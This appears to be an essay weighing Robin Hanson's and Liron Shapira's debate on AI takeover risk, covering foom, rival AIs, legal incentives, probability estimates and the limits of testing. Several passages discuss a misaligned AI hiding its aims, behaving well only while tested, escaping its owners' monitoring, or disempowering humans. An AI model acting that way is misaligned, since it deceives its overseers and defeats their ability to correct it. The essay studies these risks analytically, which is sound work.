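Hanson's August essay suggests why they might not want to. He argues that AIs are literally our descendants, because he counts as genes anything that shapes how we and those who come after us behave. By that definition, he says, culture now carries most human genes. He argues that we are giving AIs a taste for human things such as laughter, friendship, markets and law, and that they will tend to pass it on to the AIs they build. He compares fearing them as rivals to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day dominate.

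Shapira's March 2023 post predates both essays and doesn't answer this view. When the two men argued about it in 2024, Hanson said that when we travel, we check whether the law protects visitors and how often people break it, not whether the locals share our values. Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that people have to watch for sudden changes in the law, especially when moving somewhere for good. He thought one of the biggest dangers was that we would put AIs under separate legal, financial and political systems, which would leave them with fewer ties to us once they became more powerful. He wanted "shared mixed up systems", which he called the best general strategy in history for limiting harm between groups.

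Shapira later wrote that he should have made clear that Poland stood for the whole world, with nowhere else to go. A much stronger faction can decide whether a weaker one keeps its place in the courts and the economy. He thinks humans of very different abilities share an economy because the less able can still do useful work and the more able care about them. Horses lost their place when people no longer needed them for transport.

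Hanson's proposal partly answers this objection, because groups that depend on the same courts and banks have more to lose from breaking them. But Jews in Poland had lived under the same law as their neighbours, and that law didn't save them from an occupier with the power to replace it.

In his January 2024 essay, Carlsmith writes that Hanson too readily assumes legal and social incentives will continue to protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have values like ours from the claim that developers will train them to fit into the human economy. An AI could do a job well for reasons quite unlike a person's. Carlsmith adds that fear of someone different isn't always prejudice, because some differences, such as a liking for murder, are good reasons for fear.

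Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's claim that human values will change drastically even without AI, so that our biological descendants may also horrify us. He is uncomfortable with the idea of controlling future people's values, but he argues that if Hanson is right, anyone who wants the future to have value has a reason to exert more control over it. The fact that our descendants would be glad we had left them alone is not a good reason to do so, because beings devoted to maximising suffering would be glad too if we accidentally created them.

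Current law may not give AIs a reason to cooperate. In the Virginia Law Review, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that it would probably trap humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would harm both. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains that threatening AIs with punishment would not help because they already expect humans to turn them off and so have little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs certain rights supports Hanson's view that humans would be safer if AIs had a stake in the legal system, but it also means that someone has to change the law before his argument about deterrence can work.

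### Many aligned AIs

Hanson usually answers the fear of one runaway AI by saying that its rivals would restrain it. In June 2026 Shapira claimed that the rivalry itself would be lethal, even if every AI did what its owner wanted. He compares it to an unstable nuclear arms race in which fifty parties have nuclear weapons and none knows how many the others have. One party is about to complete a missile shield, so the others have a last chance to attack it. Shapira expects rival superintelligences to produce crises like this very quickly, and thinks humanity would be a casualty long before the war peaked.

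He sees two possible ways out. One is a singleton, a single aligned AI strong enough to stop anyone else from catching up. The other is a negotiated peace, if all the parties are intelligent enough to foresee how destructive a war would be. He doubts either would happen in time.

In 2023, Shapira's argument relied mainly on one AI leaping ahead, so a reader who found that implausible could dismiss most of it. By 2026, he had added an argument that applies even if power stays spread out, as Hanson expects.

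But the new argument is less developed. One participant pointed out that nuclear weapons have existed for decades without wiping us out, and that large powers, which tend to be more stable, control most of any scarce resource. Another asked how everyone could obtain a superintelligence when today's AI needs giant data centres. Shapira put the number of rival power centres at five or more and said it could easily be 5,000, although five governments would surely find it easier to make peace than 5,000 assorted groups. He also said he expects a fast foom, which would probably leave only one power centre. When a participant asked whether a single winner was the most likely outcome, he said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

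Shapira takes one of his premises from Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time" because resources have temporarily grown faster than the population. Shapira expects competition among self-replicating AIs to end this period, and thinks AIs that set land aside for humans would lose out to those that don't. Hanson would have trouble disputing that the period will end, since he expects AIs to multiply until they earn little more than subsistence. He thinks humans would still do well because they would own other assets. His view therefore depends on vast numbers of poor and very capable AIs continuing to respect human property.

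## Whether one AI could outgrow the world before anyone stopped it

Rival AIs can restrain a rogue system only if no AI gets far ahead of the others. Hanson thinks they will stay close together, because foom requires too many unlikely things to happen at once. In *Foom Update*, a May 2022 post collected in *Our Future*, he describes foom as a scenario in which an AI pulls far ahead within days or weeks by studying and rewriting itself, which also changes its values in large and unpredictable ways.

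### Hanson's requirements and Shapira's answers

The venture behind such an AI would have to stop everyone else from using its key innovation while the AI grew. In his April 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson wrote that technologies rarely advance in one big step, improve abilities across the board, or stay secret within one project for long. A technology that did all three would be rarer still. Shapira answers in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that a superintelligent system could create its own super-productive economy from scratch, whatever the human economy looked like, so competitors would pose little threat to it. But this answer doesn't cover the period before the system became superintelligent, when the venture would still have to keep its innovation secret.

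Hanson also thinks the system would have to handle enormous internal coordination problems much better than large organisations do. Shapira replies that a superintelligent AI's powers would make this difficulty minor. Here too he assumes the system already has powers that it would acquire only by coordinating larger and larger versions of itself.

Hanson also requires the system to be an agent with its own plans and goals, not a mere tool. Shapira says that a superintelligent system that doesn't look like an agent will have a part that is one, so a small modification would make the whole system an agent. Here his argument doesn't need superintelligence, because any program that is good at finding plans becomes an agent once someone lets it carry them out. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives two other reasons to expect goal-directed systems before looking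 for holes in the case. Such systems are economically valuable, and training may produce them by accident. Hanson was right that the chatbots of early 2023 were not agents of this kind. But companies now sell models that plan and carry out long tasks, so agency has become the requirement on his list that is easiest to believe will be met.

Finally, the system's values must end up far from its owners' values without the owners noticing. Hanson calls the result "nearly maximally non-aligned", by which he means orthogonal in a space with many dimensions. The AI's goals would be almost unrelated to ours, rather than opposed to them. If each set of goals is a direction in that space, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01, where 1 would mean identical goals and −1 opposite ones.

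Shapira accepts this as a fair description of what he fears, but he doesn't argue for it separately. His side can answer that the system's values need not change. Training rewards a system for how it behaves, so its aims may have differed from its owners' all along. A reader of Hanson's post asked why he expected ordinary testing to detect a system that behaved well only as a means to something else. Hanson told another reader that the main thing is to test a system's behaviour in the contexts that matter and adjust it when it deviates badly. That works if behaviour during the tests predicts behaviour afterwards, which the first reader doubted.

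### The growth that comes before superintelligence

Shapira's answers often start by assuming a superintelligence. Hanson's main objection in the comments was that a system becomes that intelligent only after it has foomed, so Shapira still had to explain why its owners would miss the early growth or fail to control it. This is a good objection to Shapira's answers about secrecy and coordination.

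One commenter replied that ordinary human failings could explain it. In March 2023, developers had no good way to measure the qualities that might make a model dangerous, and nothing like a circuit breaker to halt training when a measurement passed a limit. Most people at these companies didn't expect a sudden jump in ability, so they might not install circuit breakers even if they had something to measure. The commenter knew of one group, ARC Evals, that was trying to develop such tests, but wasn't sure it would run them during training.

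The commenter then imagined a luckier company, whose circuit breaker halts the training run. Its staff test the partly trained model and find a clear improvement and only the usual problems. Management may decide to continue, or it may pause to work on alignment without knowing how far behind the next company is. During a pause, impatient employees may leave for a less careful rival and take the discovery with them.

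This explains how owners could lose control even without a superintelligence. But it makes another of Hanson's requirements harder to meet, because if employees can carry the discovery to a rival, several companies will soon have it. That outcome is closer to Hanson's world of competing AIs than to foom.

The commenter also rejected Hanson's claim that companies test nearly all computer systems well, citing Bing as a model released without robust testing. Microsoft had launched the Bing chatbot a month earlier, and the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users. When Hanson answered that firms track revenue closely, the commenter pointed out that they often can't tell which fault cost them which sale. Customers may also find it expensive to switch, have few alternatives, or care more about other features than bugs.

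The commenter's last and more important point was that a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to hurt revenue before its takeover succeeded. This brings superintelligence back into the argument, but a much weaker system could behave the same way if it understood that bad behaviour would get it shut down. Revenue would probably rise as the system improved, so an owner who watched only revenue would see a reason to buy more computers.

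Another commenter gave two examples of faults that testing had missed. Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption library that most of the internet used. It let attackers make a server send back neighbouring contents of its memory, which might include passwords, and it went unnoticed for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular logging tool, let attackers run their own code on other people's machines by getting the tool to record a specially written line of text. It remained in the tool for about seven years, through versions 2.0 to 2.14. A different commenter added that only one or two people had maintained OpenSSL, and that a dangerous AI might likewise come from a small team with weak testing.

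These examples show that a serious fault can hide in software that millions of people use every day. Ordinary use didn't reveal either bug because both did damage only when an attacker sent the right input. A hidden aim could escape notice in a similar way if the system acted on it only when it had a real opportunity. But neither program was becoming more capable during those years, and Hanson asks how a system could become vastly more capable without its owners noticing. Growth on that scale should show up in what the system can do and how much computing it uses.

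A comment that appears to be Shapira's compares the emergence of new AI abilities to an incident in the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident by pointing out that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. The commenter thought we were similarly lucky that general conversation, which had just emerged in language models, can't rapidly feed on itself. He saw no reason to be more than 90 per cent sure that future advances would proceed at a survivable pace. But Feynman, like Fermi, could calculate how much uranium was too much, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory, so they may notice growth and still not know when to stop.

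### Whether human evolution was a jump

An AI's owners would have the least time to react to a sudden jump in its ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that such a jump had probably happened in human evolution. He thought most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were almost certainly algorithmic, meaning that our brains use better methods and aren't just larger. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, he reasoned, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn Australopithecus, an early relative of ours, into a human, humans would have evolved much sooner.

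The reader who complained of "reference class tennis" in the thread under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* thought more recent books had shown this to be very wrong. According to the reader, Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* gives fairly strong evidence that humans are unique mainly because they pass on knowledge better, not because they stumbled on a core of general intelligence. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Advantage* offers another explanation for the slow growth of the brain. Large primates already spend more than eight hours a day finding and eating food, so a bigger brain would increase their risk of starvation. The reader concluded that the fourfold increase in brain size probably mattered less than culture but more than new algorithms.

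If food limited brain size, Yudkowsky can't infer from the slow pace of evolution that better algorithms were what was missing. But a food limit also helps Shapira, who argued in the 2024 debate that natural selection kept enlarging the human head until childbirth became dangerous. Neither food nor childbirth limits the size of an AI model. If larger brains were still adding ability when those limits stopped their growth, machines might go well beyond human ability just by getting bigger. That would make a leap past us more likely, but it wouldn't make a secret one more likely, because someone would have to buy the hardware.

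Hanson takes a view close to Henrich's. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human and chimpanzee brains seem to have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching others, imitating them, controlling fine movements and speaking took humans past a threshold where they could accumulate innovations through culture. He expects AI to advance through many small improvements too, because most useful tools are specific and most innovations are small. He said researchers could test this by varying a system's architecture and the effort they put into it, and measuring how much each mattered. A 10 per cent gain from better architecture would fit his view, but a system 10 or 100 times better would change his mind, because one team could then suddenly leave the others behind.

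In 2024 Shapira objected that culture is only communication between brains, and that each idea still has to occur in some brain. He thought better brains would improve ape culture, but an ape that was good at copying physicists wouldn't discover relativity. Hanson defined culture more broadly, to include working out which of other people's behaviours are worth copying. He didn't rule out that a brain a quarter of the size could have supported it. When Shapira asked why our brains had grown so large, Hanson mentioned the theory that clever analysis of social situations was an advantage. Shapira later asked why the same cleverness shouldn't also explain better tools, which seems a fair question.

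Shapira also used chess as an example. In 1970 someone might have argued that people play well because they learn from books and one another's games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, later learned from the rules alone to play far better than people. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, and the outcome of each was clear, whereas a system trying to improve a drug or a factory has to wait for real-world results.

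Shapira's better argument accepts Hanson's account of growth. Hanson said that innovation consists of invention and diffusion, and that diffusion usually matters more. Shapira replied that an idea could spread inside one large AI in under a millisecond. So even if culture explains human success, a single system might reproduce culture's main advantage internally. Also by Hanson's account, modest changes in the brain were enough to take humans past a threshold and eventually make them dominant. Hanson can still say that this took hundreds of thousands of years, but he can't infer that a change will have minor consequences just because it is small.

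### Multiplying seven assumptions

Hanson puts the probability of foom at "much less than one percent" in his essay for Quillette. In the 2024 debate he explained his low estimate by listing seven things that must all be true:

1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. Its abilities improve across a broad range of tasks.
4. It has goals and plans and acts on them.
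5. It no longer serves its creators.
6. Its values have changed from theirs.
7. No other AI notices and opposes its seizure of power.

If each of the seven has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128 (about 0.8 per cent).

Shapira called this a known trick, because dividing almost any forecast into enough steps makes it look unlikely. Safety, for example, might require careful laboratories, regulators able to order a pause, and so on. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to name an underlying event that made the seven assumptions come true together. Hanson is right to ask for this, since the calculation depends on how likely each assumption is once the earlier ones have come true. If the first has a 50 per cent chance and each later one has a 90 per cent chance given those before it, the chance of all seven is 0.5 × 0.9⁶,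 or about 27 per cent. That is 34 times the result when each has only a 50 per cent chance given those before it.

Some of the assumptions clearly make others more likely. A system whose values have moved far from its creators' is unlikely to keep serving them for long. A general-purpose system is also likely to improve broadly. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, observed that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, whereas a person usually improves in only a few areas in a year.

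Whether monitoring would fail is harder to settle. Shapira wrote after the debate that if a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals contrary to ours, monitoring has probably failed. That is true, but only because he starts from a point at which the growth has already happened. The 50 per cent probability of rapid improvement must then include the chance that nobody stops it. If it covers only the start of the growth, the chance that owners miss the rest may be well below 90 per cent. This restates Hanson's objection about early growth in terms of probability.

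The total also depends heavily on the first number. If rapid self-improvement has a 5 per cent chance and the later assumptions keep their 90 per cent, the total falls to 2.7 per cent. To reach his P(doom) of about 50 per cent by this route alone, Shapira would need an average of about 91 per cent across all seven steps. But he doesn't have to rely on this route alone, because he thinks slower growth could also end in disaster. Hanson's product is an estimate for foom, so a low P(doom) also requires the other routes to be unlikely.

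### AI's part in AI research

In a May 2022 post included in *Our Future*, Hanson wrote that the impressive new systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement. He also noted that the best were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against one system pulling far ahead.

The first observation is out of date, because AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research in recent years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that perhaps nothing is as significant as using AI to speed up AI research. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Shapira links to in the notes to his June 2026 debates, goes much further, predicting that within a year of fully automating coding, developers would have systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

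But writing code is only part of research, so a company could automate all its coding and still have to wait for good ideas and experimental results. In his March 2023 note, Hanson also required that the system itself be good at designing and testing new architectures, not just help researchers work faster. Altman's remark doesn't show that any system has met that standard.

Even so, AI now contributes to its own development, which makes Hanson's first assumption more plausible than it was when he wrote. Several companies are pursuing this at once and discussing it publicly, unlike the single secretive venture that foom requires. That supports Hanson's expectation that owners would see early growth, but it gives much less support to the idea that they would stop it, because faster AI research is their goal.

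### What testing can detect

Developers also have better measures of AI capability than they had in 2023. ARC Evals, the group the commenter mentioned, has since become the independent organisation METR. It estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails about half the time. In early 2026, the newsletter *AI #157* reported 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and called this a faster rise than expected. Owners can watch measures like this as well as revenue.

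But tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers asked in the wrong way or gave it too little time, and someone else may later get it to succeed. Hidden aims are even harder to find, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. More tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises them too.

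One commenter in 2023 asked how anyone could tell what a system was doing from its output alone. Looking inside the model might reveal more, but the commenter thought interpretability, the study of how models work internally, was at a very early stage. Hanson's argument requires owners to catch a hidden aim before the system is strong enough to act on it, and behavioural tests alone can't guarantee that.
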